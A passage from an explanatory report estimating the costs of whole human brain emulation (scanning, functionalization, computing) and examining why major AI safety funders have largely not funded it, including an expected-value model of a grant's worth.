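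Nobody has built the combined instrument or tried expansion microscopy at anything near the scale of a human brain. Zanichelli and colleagues list uneven swelling, distortion and differences between batches as unsolved problems, especially at the large expansions needed for synapses. Recording chemical detail could also raise the cost. Each imaging pass can show four to six kinds of protein, so an emulation that needed 20 kinds would take perhaps four passes. A one-year scan would then require 64,000 microscopes and cost $11–16 billion.

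The $4 billion also leaves out the cost of handling tissue and storing images. Technicians would cut the brain into 1.2 million blocks and spend 1.5 to 2.5 hours handling each, which is a year's work for about 900 to 1,500 people. Even after hundredfold compression, the images would fill about 10 exabytes (10 million terabytes). Storing them for a year would cost about $2.4 billion in the cloud or $100–500 million on the programme's own hardware.

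Claude, which wrote most of the memo's appendices, made two mistakes here. The memo gives the expanded size of each one-millimetre block as 16 centimetres on a side, but a sixteenfold expansion gives 16 millimetres, so the gel would take up a thousandth of the space allowed for it. The memo also lists 6.5 hours of imaging per block, which is enough for only a thousandth of a block. Imaging a full block would take nearly five days even on a fast microscope. Neither mistake changes the total of 16,000 scope-years.

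### Working out the rules

According to the memo, neuroscientists already understand fairly well how neurons respond from one millisecond to the next, and the update rules will be the expensive part. To find them, researchers could grow human neurons of a known type in a dish, expose them to a chosen pattern of stimulation and surrounding chemicals, wait for a set time, then fix the cells and record their molecular state. Fixing kills the cells, so each measurement shows one moment. The memo puts the cost at $30 to $100 per measurement, plus equipment.

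| Measurements | Microscopes | Automated culture systems | Total for a one-year campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 60 | 5 | about $100 million |
| 10 million | 600 | 50 | $0.5–1 billion |
| 100 million | 6,000 | 500 | $5–10 billion |

Nobody knows how many measurements functionalization would take. Suppose there are 1,000 types of neuron, and researchers test each in 10 starting states, with 10 patterns of input, over 10 lengths of time. That makes a million measurements. If the rules also depend on 10 mixtures of hormones and other signalling chemicals, and on 10 variants of the relevant genes, the number rises to 100 million. A million measurements would add little to the cost of a $4 billion scan, but 100 million would cost more than the scan.

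A neuron in a dish may also follow different rules from one in a brain, and more measurements in dishes wouldn't reveal this. The alternative is to simulate the molecules inside a synapse on a computer, which shows the whole process instead of only its end state. At present one simulated measurement would cost $20,000 to $2 million, so a million of them would cost at least $20 billion. Better algorithms might greatly reduce that cost, whereas experiments on living cells will always need cells, chemicals and microscope time.

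Schons gives no separate cost estimate for functionalization. He proposes a series of larger and larger studies, probably costing tens of millions of dollars, to find out how much data researchers need to infer neurons' activity from structure and molecules. The one dataset he describes in detail, the activity and wiring of a single larval zebrafish, has cost more than $10 million since 2019.

### Running one emulation

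Running costs depend mostly on the synapses. A human brain has about 170 trillion of them. In the more detailed of Zanichelli and colleagues' two models, a computer updates each synapse 10,000 times per second of brain time, using about eight operations each time:

$$1.7 \times 10^{14} \times 10^{4} \times 8 \approx 1.4 \times 10^{19}\ \text{operations per second}$$

This is about a thousandth of what the 2008 roadmap assumed for a similar level of detail. It would still take more than 200,000 H100s, the Nvidia chips that many AI companies use, but most of the work is unnecessary. A typical neuron fires only about once a second, so a program can leave a synapse alone until a signal arrives. That reduces the arithmetic so much that memory becomes the limit, because the chips have to hold the state of every synapse whether it is active or not. The memo's central estimate is about 2 petabytes,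 and an H100 has 80 gigabytes:

$$\frac{2 \times 10^{15}\ \text{bytes}}{8 \times 10^{10}\ \text{bytes}} = 25{,}000\ \text{chips}$$

The central estimate is that the emulation would need about 20,000 chips. At $2 per chip per hour, it would cost about $40,000 an hour to run, with a range of $20,000 to $80,000. This assumes engineers could delete many of the weakest synapses to save memory, which nobody has shown to be safe in a detailed brain model. Without that step, the estimate is about 40,000 chips.

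Schons also estimates 20,000 chips for a human brain, but the agreement is partly a coincidence. He appears to model the simplest possible neurons, while the memo models more detailed neurons and synapses that learn, then saves memory by storing some numbers less precisely and deleting synapses.

According to the memo, an emulation could run up to five times as fast as a person. Beyond that, the chips wouldn't finish their calculations and exchange signals before the next step was due. An hour of human-equivalent thought would therefore cost between $8,000 and $40,000, or 40 to 200 times the $200 an hour that a senior professional might charge. An emulated engineer would cost $16–80 million for a 2,000-hour working year. If the world has the equivalent of 100 million H100s at the end of 2027, as one forecast used in the memo suggests, 1% of them could run 50 emulations. The plans to have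 thousands of trusted copies supervise AI would need far more chips.

These are prices for today's chips, and nobody expects a human emulation soon. In *If and when the first whole human brain is successfully emulated*, 41 forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus put the cost of the first one at about $5,300 per hour of its experience. Their range, from $90 to $236,000, is wide enough to include all the memo's figures. If prices fell tenfold every 6.4 years, the rate Sandberg and Bostrom found for ordinary computers, the memo's figures would reach $200 an hour in 10 to 15 years. Memory prices may fall more slowly, and the AI systems competing with emulations would get cheaper too.

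The main estimates therefore cover different parts of the bill:

| Estimate | Scanning | Tracing and proofreading | Functionalization | Running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wellcome, mouse | $200–300 million | $7–21 billion, plus about $800 million for software tracing | Not counted | Not counted |
| Payne, mouse | $80–220 million with tracing | Included with scanning | Not counted | Not counted |
| Schons, human wiring map | About $100 billion with tracing | Included with scanning | Not counted | Not counted |
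| 2026 memo, human | $4 billion, or $100 billion with electron microscopes | Assumes that AI does it cheaply | $100 million to $10 billion | $40,000 an hour |

### The lowest estimates

At the 2023 workshop, Song, who appears in the Foresight Institute's report under her earlier name, Robert McIntyre, said that researchers could scan every synapse in a human brain within a year for less than $100 million. The summary of her talk doesn't show how she reached that figure. At $200,000 each, $100 million would buy 500 microscopes and leave nothing for staff, chemicals or storage. Each microscope would have to scan 2,400 cubic millimetres in the year. The fast microscopes in the memo's $4 billion estimate, which don't exist yet, would each scan about 75. To meet Song's figure, microscopes would have to be about 30 times faster than those, or about 30 times cheaper.

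Song argued that the transformers behind language models could learn the "structural language" of the brain in the same way. That might make tracing much cheaper and help researchers infer what neurons do from how they look. It wouldn't speed up microscope imaging unless the software could work from much coarser images.

Logan Collins's claim that one X-ray facility could scan a human brain in about a year depends on resolution. He assumed 300-nanometre pixels and tissue expanded fourfold. If the pixels apply to the expanded tissue, each covers 75 nanometres of the original brain. *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* (2024) puts the resolution needed to trace fine fibres and synapses at a few tens of nanometres. Going from 75 to 15 nanometres would mean recording 125 times as many points. Foresight acknowledges in its summary that tracing may need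 finer pixels, better contrast and longer imaging.

An existing project shows how much this matters. SYNAPSE, a collaboration of roughly ten X-ray facilities in the Asia-Pacific region, has imaged brain tissue at one cubic millimetre a minute and is aiming for 0.2 cubic millimetres a second, both with pixels of 300 nanometres. At the faster speed, one beamline could cover a human brain in about 70 days, but the images wouldn't show individual synapses. Expanding the tissue fourfold makes it 64 times larger, so the scan would take about 12 years. Expanding it twentyfold, which would bring the pixels down to 15 nanometres, makes it 8,000 times larger:

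$$\frac{1.2 \times 10^{6} \times 8{,}000\ \text{mm}^3}{0.2\ \text{mm}^3\ \text{per second}} \approx 4.8 \times 10^{10}\ \text{seconds} \approx 1{,}500\ \text{years}$$

X-ray microscopes have reached resolutions finer than 40 nanometres under special laboratory conditions, so large expansions of the tissue may not be necessary. Zanichelli and colleagues still consider dense X-ray mapping of a human brain untested.

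Both low cost estimates cover only scanning. Even if Song and Collins were right, a programme would still have to pay for functionalization and computers.

### A programme in stages

Zanichelli and colleagues think researchers should begin with small animals, where they can record most of the neurons, map all the wiring and check the model against the living brain. Their summary lists projects by price, from workshops and literature surveys at about $100,000 up to a human emulation at more than $10 billion. Schons gives dates for the larger ones.

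| Stage | Budget | Date | What it would test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm, from recording to model | $10 million or more | Not given | Whether the full set of measurements produces a working model of about 300 neurons |
| Insect or young fish | $100 million to the low hundreds of millions | 3 to 8 years | How much data a good model needs, and which biological details it can leave out |
| Mouse | About $1 billion | 2030s | Whether modellers can infer neurons' behaviour from structure when they can't record them all |
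| Human | Tens of billions | Late 2040s | Whether the same methods work at about 1,000 times the size |

The worm is a harder starting point than its size suggests. A crawling worm twists into loops and swings its head faster than software can follow, and the best recordings of moving worms cover less than a third of their neurons. Schons therefore expects the first good emulation to be of a larval zebrafish. He would spend the money on a production line for recording and scanning many adult insects or young fish, so that researchers could add or remove one kind of data at a time and see whether the models improved. They could also study learning and the role of non-neuronal cells, which current models mostly ignore.

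Even cheaper tests are possible. One group at the 2023 workshop wanted to copy a memory from the simplest possible set of neurons. It estimated that this would cost about $550,000 if an existing laboratory took part, and just under $1 million plus building costs if not. It hoped for a proof of concept within a year.

Schons calls his budgets and dates for mammals optimistic and says they depend on success with small animals. He says the costs could easily be ten times higher, and that the mouse could take ten more years and the human 20 to 50 more. With the longest delay and the higher costs, a human emulation would arrive close to the end of the century and cost several hundred billion dollars. His optimistic total for a human emulation is in the tens of billions, less than the $100 billion he gives for the first human wiring map. The $100 billion figure uses today's prices, so he seems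 to expect equipment to become much cheaper. He doesn't include the cost of copying a particular person. He expects the first emulations to be generic, because researchers will have to combine data from many individuals.

The advantage of going in stages is that a funder can stop. Suppose the insect stage costs $200 million, the mouse $1 billion and the human $30 billion, and that each of the first two has an even chance of justifying the next. The expected spending is

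$$0.2 + 0.5 \times 1 + 0.25 \times 30 = 8.2\ \text{billion dollars}$$

instead of $31.2 billion, and the first decision concerns less than 1% of the full amount. Zanichelli and colleagues don't expect philanthropists to pay for everything. For the human stage they imagine a coalition of governments, donors and companies on the scale of the Human Genome Project or CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, in about a decade or more.

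### What money can speed up

A larger budget shortens a scan because microscopes can work on different blocks of tissue at the same time. With $N$ of the fast microscopes, and a fixed time $t_{\text{prep}}$ for the chemistry,

$$\text{scan time} \approx t_{\text{prep}} + \frac{16{,}000\ \text{scope-years}}{N}$$

Four thousand microscopes would take a little over four years to image the brain and cost up to $1 billion. Sixty-four thousand would take just over three months but cost up to $16 billion, because each would do much less work on that brain. Fixing, swelling and staining the tissue would still take several weeks, however many microscopes there were. Money could also pay for technicians, storage and computers for tracing, and that work is easy to divide up.

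Functionalization is harder to split into parallel work. A laboratory can run thousands of dishes at once, but neurons grown from stem cells take one to three months to mature, and researchers need the results of one round before they can design the next. Testing whether a model's memories change correctly over a month requires observing living tissue or animals for at least a month. The main stages also have to happen in order. Researchers need some of the update rules before they can test an emulated mouse, and they should have a working emulated mouse before they destroy a human brain.

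In the memo, Schons tried to estimate the shortest possible schedule by assuming that superintelligent AI handled all the software, planning and analysis, and that the programme spent about $10 billion on equipment. The remaining steps would take about six months if everything worked the first time, and more realistically over a year. Schons doubts that AI would shorten the work as much as people expect, because the process has dozens of interdependent steps and many of them can go no faster than the chemical reactions involved.

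Mistakes would also take time to correct. Scanning destroys the brain, and researchers might discover only afterwards that they had needed to label one more protein. They could reuse the microscopes, but they would have to scan another person's brain.

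## Why the main AI safety funders have mostly stayed out

Several organisations that fund work to reduce AI risk could afford the early stages of an emulation programme. Five of the best known have funded brain-mapping tools, a study of the brain's computing power and a brain preservation company. Their public grant records, some of which are incomplete, show no programme to emulate a brain, and none of the five seems to have explained why.

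### What the grant lists show

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the largest AI safety funder. It recommends grants to wealthy donors, chiefly Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In a job advertisement reposted by Jobgether, it said it had directed over $5 billion in grants since 2014 and recommended more than $1 billion in 2025.

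Open Philanthropy came closest to funding emulation with two gifts to Boyden's laboratory at MIT. The first, in 2016, was $2,970,000 for equipment and up to nine researchers over two years. Good Ventures said the brain-mapping work had a realistic but highly uncertain chance of success, would matter a great deal to neuroscience if it worked, and looked too unconventional to attract other money. Open Philanthropy had considered the laboratory because Dario Amodei, then its scientific adviser and now chief executive of Anthropic, recommended it. Its largest concern was how heavily it had relied on him, since it had only a limited sense of how the project compared with others in neuroscience.

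The second gift was $3 million over two years to develop expansion microscopy and use it on the brains of various animals. Open Philanthropy's *Massachusetts Institute of Technology Synthetic Neurobiology Group* (2018) classes the gift as scientific research. Open Philanthropy hoped the method would show how the tightly packed cells of vertebrate brains connect, at a much lower cost. It did not mention emulation or AI safety in either case.

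Open Philanthropy also studied how much computing power it would take to match the human brain's abilities, and consulted Stephen Larson of OpenWorm. Joseph Carlsmith's report on the study (2020) gave a central estimate of $10^{15}$ operations per second. That is less than a ten-thousandth of the raw arithmetic in a detailed emulation, because a program can do the brain's work without copying its parts. The study helps people forecast when AI might match human abilities, and it didn't require building a brain model.

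The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes money mainly for Jaan Tallinn, who said in 2019 that he doubted emulated people could keep pace with AI. The fund expected to distribute $21.29 million in the second half of 2023, and its list of more than 100 recipients for that period doesn't mention emulation, although many entries give only a short title (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023). The list does include a project on vegan nutrition and a group that studies voting methods, so the fund didn't reject every unusual idea.

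Six people, whom the fund calls recommenders, each stated how much value they saw in giving more money to each applicant, and an algorithm let them take turns allocating it. This system favours projects that at least one recommender is excited about, even if the others aren't. The lack of emulation grants therefore means that either nobody applied for money for emulation or none of the six valued it enough. Outsiders can't tell which, because the fund doesn't list failed applications.

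According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025), Tallinn was the only funder of that year's $34.92 million round. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025), an analysis on the Effective Altruism Forum, classified 86% of the money as AI and 7% as biosecurity. The remaining $2.4 million or so is the most that emulation could have received, unless the analyst counted emulation as AI. The only money the fund is known to have given in this area is about half a million dollars to Nectome, for preserving brains rather than emulating them.

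It is harder to be sure about the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes smaller grants. The report *July 2021* (Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, 2021) listed $982,469 for 18 grantees and announced that public reports on grants were now optional. The fund could therefore have paid for emulation work without outsiders knowing.

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced technology, contributed about $1.5 million to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2023 round, all of which went to four organisations that work on AI and policy. The institute's *2025 Grants* lists only some of that year's awards. Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, runs a Digital Sentience Fund for work on the wellbeing of AI systems. An emulated person might be a digital being with interests, but the fund is concerned with how to treat such beings, while an emulation programme would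 have to create one.

| Funder | Money in the records above | Closest grants to emulation |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Over $1 billion in 2025 | $5.97 million to Boyden's laboratory, in two gifts |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $21.29 million in late 2023; $34.92 million in 2025 | About $500,000 to Nectome |
| Long-Term Future Fund | $982,469 in July 2021 | None known; reports optional since 2021 |
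| Future of Life Institute | About $1.5 million in the 2023 round | None in that round |
| Longview Philanthropy | Not established | Digital Sentience Fund, on the wellbeing of AI |

### What funders have said

Luke Muehlhauser, who works on AI governance grants at what was then Open Philanthropy, warned in late 2024 that a rejection alone doesn't show why it declined a project, and that most of the guesses he had seen were wrong. He said that very often he and his colleagues think a project is good but aren't the right people to fund it, or have other priorities that quarter. He added that most of their AI money had gone to training people and basic research because they were so uncertain about the risks. That policy could exclude emulation without anyone having evaluated it.

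Grantmakers may also have thought very little about brain emulation. In *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, a discussion of Dalrymple's plan to upload a person within ten years, the organiser called the plan "huge if true" and said people he talked to generally hadn't heard of it. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on the subject, the careers charity 80,000 Hours rates emulation a "potential highest priority area", meaning it might rank among the top global problems if someone examined it more thoroughly.

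The closest thing to a funder's reasoning is the 2026 memo whose cost estimates appear above. A LessWrong user, djbinder, wrote it and describes himself as a physicist on Open Philanthropy's biosecurity team and a former research scholar at the Future of Humanity Institute. This matches Damon Binder, who joined the biosecurity team in September 2022, according to Coefficient Giving's page *Damon Binder*. Binder doesn't present the memo as his employer's position, and he doesn't work on its AI grants. But he evaluates emulation as a grantmaker would and concludes that funding it before AGI is probably not cost-effective.

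### Emulation after AGI

Binder's main objection is timing. He expects AGI within 20 years, probably within five to ten, and doesn't think a human emulation will exist before the mid-2040s. He sees essentially no overlap between the two timelines, and believes everyone who has thought about it agrees.

How well this argument holds up depends on when AGI is expected. As of July 2026, about 1,900 Metaculus forecasters expected the first general AI system in October 2032. Schons's optimistic date for a human emulation is the late 2040s, about 15 years or more later. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) reports later AGI dates, with a median of 2050 among its experts and 2047 among people with a record of accurate forecasting. Those dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, and they use a demanding definition, under which AI must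 outperform all but the top tenth of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute has also suggested that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

If the experts are right, emulation has a small but real chance of coming first. They put an 80% chance on AGI arriving this century, and half of that falls after 2050, which leaves about a 60% chance that AGI arrives later than 2050 or not before 2100. In Sandberg's 2014 model, the chance of emulation by 2053 was about 20%, counting the runs in which computers never became powerful enough. If the two are independent, the chance that emulation exists by the early 2050s and AGI doesn't is roughly

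$$0.6 \times 0.2 = 0.12$$

or one in eight. This is generous to emulation, because Sandberg assumed that researchers would be able to turn a scan into a working model. Schons's dates are also for a generic brain, which Binder suspects would have fixed synapses, and not for a trusted person who can learn.

*Digital people could make AI safer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, concedes that emulation probably won't arrive first but argues that the neuroscience behind it may be useful sooner, for example in brain-computer interfaces. This is a reason to fund interfaces, and a donor who accepts it would choose neuroscience projects by how soon they produce something useful and might never fund whole brain emulation.

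Emulation could still matter if it came soon after AGI, with AI doing much of the research. Binder estimates that working out the rules neurons follow would take 3 to 12 months, testing on mice 2 to 4, and scanning a human 2 to 4, for a total of 7 to 20 months. Meanwhile, companies would be improving AI that was already as capable as people, so emulations would arrive too late unless governments had stopped AI development and kept it stopped.

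### Cheaper labour from AI

Binder also thinks emulations would be poor value even if they arrived in time. An hour of an emulated person's work would cost about $40,000, far more than a professional charges. A language model can write a 2,000-word memo for a few cents, while an emulated person would need several hours, making the memo roughly a million times as expensive. The 20,000 chips needed to run one emulation could instead run between 1,250 and 2,500 copies of a leading AI model.

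He doesn't expect the gap to close, because the brain evolved under tight physical limits and much of it serves functions other than abstract thought. A faithful copy would inherit these inefficiencies, which AI developers can leave out.

Advocates could reply that engineers might *distill* an emulation by training a much smaller network to imitate it. If the distilled emulation needed only the $10^{15}$ operations per second in Carlsmith's estimate, one modern chip could run it for about $2 an hour. But Carlsmith was estimating what it takes to match human abilities in general, and a network could have those abilities without being a good copy of anyone. The training data would also be expensive. To learn how someone's beliefs change over a year, engineers might have to run the full emulation for a year, at a cost of about $350 million. They would be putting a person through that year to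 collect the data, which Binder thinks may be a serious moral problem.

Cost matters less if people want emulations for their judgement. A government that trusted one person to decide whether an AI was safe to release might pay $40,000 an hour for an emulation of her, but only if it needed many copies or wanted to reset her memory between inspections, as Shulman proposed. Otherwise it could hire the woman herself for $200 an hour.

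### Grants that others would overtake

Binder also thinks that most work done now to help emulation follow AGI quickly would be wasted. The hardest step, working out the update rules, probably needs AI close to AGI, and such an AI could redo most of the earlier research. A mouse connectome finished in 2032 would be useful only if its makers had happened to label the right molecules, and they couldn't know which were right until they understood the rules. Money would also be hard to spend quickly, because training scientists and equipping laboratories takes years. Binder puts emulation-specific funding in the low tens of millions of dollars a year, so a $1 billion grant would be 10 to 50 times the field's annual budget.

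A philanthropist might also fund work that others would have paid for anyway. In 2016, Open Philanthropy thought other funders were unlikely to support Boyden's project. Four years later, the US National Institutes of Health awarded him $2,690,712 for closely related work on mapping proteins with expansion microscopy, according to a record republished by AI Analytics. Either the early gift helped make a risky method respectable, or the public money would have come anyway. Investors have since put far larger sums into companies looking for the brain's algorithms, but companies trying to build better AI have little reason to study how one person's memories change over a month.

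An older argument on LessWrong gives donors another reason to wait. The easier a change is to foresee, the more likely governments and companies are to prepare for it, so donors who care about the distant future should concentrate on dangers that may arrive with little warning. By that standard, donors should fund emulation early only if neuroscience, not computing power, turns out to be the last obstacle in Sandberg's model.

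These arguments apply more to equipment and data than to people. Schons points out that scanning depends on skills scientists acquire through years of laboratory work, and an AI that can plan an experiment still needs a person or a very capable robot to carry it out. Funding a few dozen young researchers would be cheap, and their skills wouldn't become obsolete as quickly as a dataset would.

### Size, harm and reputation

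An insect programme would cost $100 million or more, about three times the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round. Coefficient Giving could fund it with a tenth of the grant money it recommends in a year, so cost can't be the only reason it has stayed out. Cost also doesn't explain the absence of smaller grants, since the proposal to copy a simple memory into software would take about $550,000.

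Even the memory project would be expensive for the Long-Term Future Fund. The fund's 18 grants in July 2021 averaged about $55,000, so the project would cost as much as ten average grants. In *Long-Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations* (2023), a fund manager reported making comparisons like this more often than calculating expected value. When a grant costs ten times as much as one that only just deserves funding, the manager asks whether ten more grants like the smaller one would do more good. The memory project would have to do more good than ten modest grants, perhaps for people starting careers in AI safety. It might, but its benefits would come much later and depend on many further steps.

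None of the five funders has publicly cited the objection in Benson-Tilsen's *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* as a reason for staying out. The objection would also count against Open Philanthropy's microscopy gifts, since better brain maps are among the results in dispute.

Reputation is the explanation with the least evidence. The Nectome affair gave funders a reason to avoid anything that looked like mind uploading. One participant in the discussion of Muehlhauser's post suspected that Open Philanthropy judged projects less accurately where Good Ventures had strong feelings about reputation, because the staff needed to stay on good terms with their main donor. The same person thought Good Ventures supplied more than 95% of the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced, but Muehlhauser denied this. Nobody in the exchange mentioned emulation. Boyden, whose laboratory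 had been Nectome's partner, received his second gift from Open Philanthropy in 2018, the year MIT dropped the company, and his federal award two years later, so the affair didn't stop either funder from supporting his tools.

### Binder's expected-value model

Binder combines several of these objections in one calculation. Since he doesn't see how emulations could matter while companies are free to keep improving AI, he counts only futures in which governments agree to a worldwide pause after AGI. In those futures, a grant made today would help if it sped up emulation enough for it to arrive before the pause collapsed.

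To estimate how much time a $100 million grant would save, he guessed how much the whole field would otherwise spend before AGI and how many months that work would take off the later schedule. He then credited the grant with a share of those months equal to its share of total spending, including the grant itself.

| Years until AGI | Field's spending by then | The grant's share | Months the whole field saves | Months the grant saves |
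|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $100 million | 50% | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 5 | $250 million | 30% | 1 | 0.3 |
| 10 | $600 million | 15% | 2 | 0.3 |
| 20 | $3 billion | 3% | 3 | 0.1 |

The saving hardly changes between 3 and 10 years because, with more time, the field achieves more but the grant becomes a smaller part of it. Binder uses a saving of 0.3 months, or about nine days.

Let $h$ be the chance each month that the pause collapses, $T$ the number of months emulation takes after AGI, and $\Delta$ the months saved. The pause survives until month $T$ with probability $e^{-hT}$. The grant makes a difference only if the pause then collapses within the next $\Delta$ months, before emulation would otherwise have been ready. For small $\Delta$, the chance of this is

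$$V \approx h\,\Delta\,e^{-hT}$$

A very fragile pause collapses long before anyone can finish an emulation, and a very stable one lasts long enough without the grant. The value is therefore highest in between. Setting the derivative with respect to $h$ to zero gives $h = 1/T$, and with $T = 12$ the most the grant can achieve is

$$V_{\max} = \frac{\Delta}{eT} = \frac{0.3}{2.718 \times 12} \approx 0.9\%$$

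Since a real pause is unlikely to have exactly the collapse rate that makes the grant most useful, Binder lowers this to 0.3%. He then assumes a 10% chance that emulations would be useful at all, and a 10% chance that politics would allow the pause if they were. In that 1% of futures, he supposes that having emulations in time would cut existential risk by 10 percentage points, or 1,000 *basis points*, each a hundredth of a percentage point. The expected benefit is

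$$0.003 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 \times 1{,}000 = 0.03\ \text{basis points}$$

for a tenth of a billion dollars, or 0.3 basis points per billion dollars, a measure that grantmakers use to compare projects. By the same method, $10 million would buy 1.5 basis points per billion, because Binder thinks it would save half as much time for a tenth of the money. He says a grant of that size could potentially be worth making. A $1 billion programme would buy only 0.05.

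A low score here means the grant compares poorly with other ways of reducing existential risk. Cutting the risk by 0.03 basis points would save, on average, about 24,000 of the eight billion people alive today, if the catastrophe would otherwise kill everyone. That is around $4,200 a life, close to common estimates for the best global health charities.

### The model with an advocate's numbers

An advocate could reasonably change several of Binder's guesses. Suppose she gives a 30% chance that emulations would be useful and a 30% chance that a pause is possible, and keeps the rest of Binder's guesses. Suppose she also thinks early work would last, so that the grant saves two months instead of nine days. Then $V$ could be at most about 6%, and she uses 5%.

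| Input | Binder | More hopeful about usefulness and politics | Also more hopeful about early work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months saved by $100 million | 0.3 | 0.3 | 2 |
| Chance that the saving decides whether emulation beats the collapse | 0.3% | 0.3% | 5% |
| Chance that emulations are useful | 10% | 30% | 30% |
| Chance of a pause | 10% | 30% | 30% |
| Risk removed if both hold | 1,000 basis points | 1,000 basis points | 1,000 basis points |
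| Basis points per billion dollars | 0.3 | 2.7 | 45 |

The last figure is 150 times Binder's, and most of the difference comes from the months saved. His memo is inconsistent about whether scanning mice early would save time. In his schedule, the main steps mostly follow one another, and testing on mice takes two to four months before anyone scans a human. In his model, mouse scanning runs alongside the work on neurons' rules, so doing it early saves nothing. If the schedule is right, a team that had already perfected its scanning on mice might save some of those months, but probably not all, because a full test also needs the rules. Two months is still a lot to expect from one grant, since Binder thinks the whole field would save only that much in ten years.

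The model also leaves out the chance that emulation comes before AGI. If $100 million raised that chance by one in 10,000, and emulation coming first were also worth 1,000 basis points, this would add 1 basis point per billion, more than three times Binder's total. Nobody can estimate a change that small. Someone with short timelines would call it zero, while someone who expects AGI after 2050 could easily believe one in 10,000.

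Binder leaves out possible harm too, having judged the acceleration of AI negligible. Benson-Tilsen's illustration of a 30-year pause values two years of delay at 10 basis points of safety or more. At that rate, the 0.8 days by which Binder expects the grant to bring AGI forward would cost at least

$$10 \times \frac{0.8}{730} \approx 0.01\ \text{basis points}$$

That is a third of the 0.03 gain Binder expects from the grant. It would be too small to matter for an advocate with the most hopeful numbers.

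### Making people smarter instead

A donor who wants better minds working on AI safety could instead fund *human intelligence amplification*, which covers choosing or editing the genes of embryos, as well as drugs, gene therapies or implants for adults. Benson-Tilsen prefers it to emulation. A prospective donor who doubted that researchers would make AI safe in time asked him which approach was more likely to succeed, and he referred them to a comparison of methods he had written. The donor guessed that emulation would need much more money, but that its progress would be easier to measure and that it might face less regulation.

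Amplification avoids the problems that make emulation hard to trust. Nobody has to work out how synapses change, because the amplified person has an ordinary living brain. She learns, sleeps and has a social life, and she needs a salary rather than 20,000 chips. Making her more intelligent also wouldn't give AI companies a model of the cortex. However, she can't be copied or returned to an earlier state, and she may be as selfish as anyone else or go to work for a company racing to build AGI.

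Amplification through embryos is also slow. A child born in 2030 would turn 25 in 2055, which is later than Schons's optimistic date for an emulation and more than 20 years after the Metaculus date for AGI. Methods for adults would be faster, but nobody has shown that any of them makes a healthy person much more intelligent. Both approaches therefore have the same weakness if AGI is close. If AGI is decades away, amplification looks better than emulation, since animal breeders have changed inherited traits for centuries and nobody has emulated a worm.

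The donor was probably too optimistic about regulation. Many countries ban editing genes that children inherit, but scanning a person's brain for an emulation would destroy it, and lawmakers would be unlikely to ignore that. A preference for amplification also doesn't explain the main funders' record, because no grant on the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2023 list is labelled as genetic enhancement either.

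### Who does pay

Most of the money that helps emulation comes from funders with other goals. The National Institutes of Health and Wellcome want to advance medicine, and Astera wants principles for building AI. If emulation becomes possible, these funders will probably deserve much of the credit, and none of them has to accept the safety argument to fund this work.

Foresight is the main exception. Its call for proposals, *Exciting announcement launching our grant for underexplored approaches to AI safety*, lists emulation and cheaper lo-fi uploading, and justifies them with the differential-development argument. Foresight has looked for support outside the usual AI safety donors. According to the institute's *November 2024 Newsletter* (2024), Niamh Peren described Foresight's emulation grants and prizes at DevCon in Bangkok, a conference for developers of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum.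 Protocol Labs, which sponsored the Berkeley workshop, also built a cryptocurrency network, and McCaleb made his fortune in cryptocurrency.
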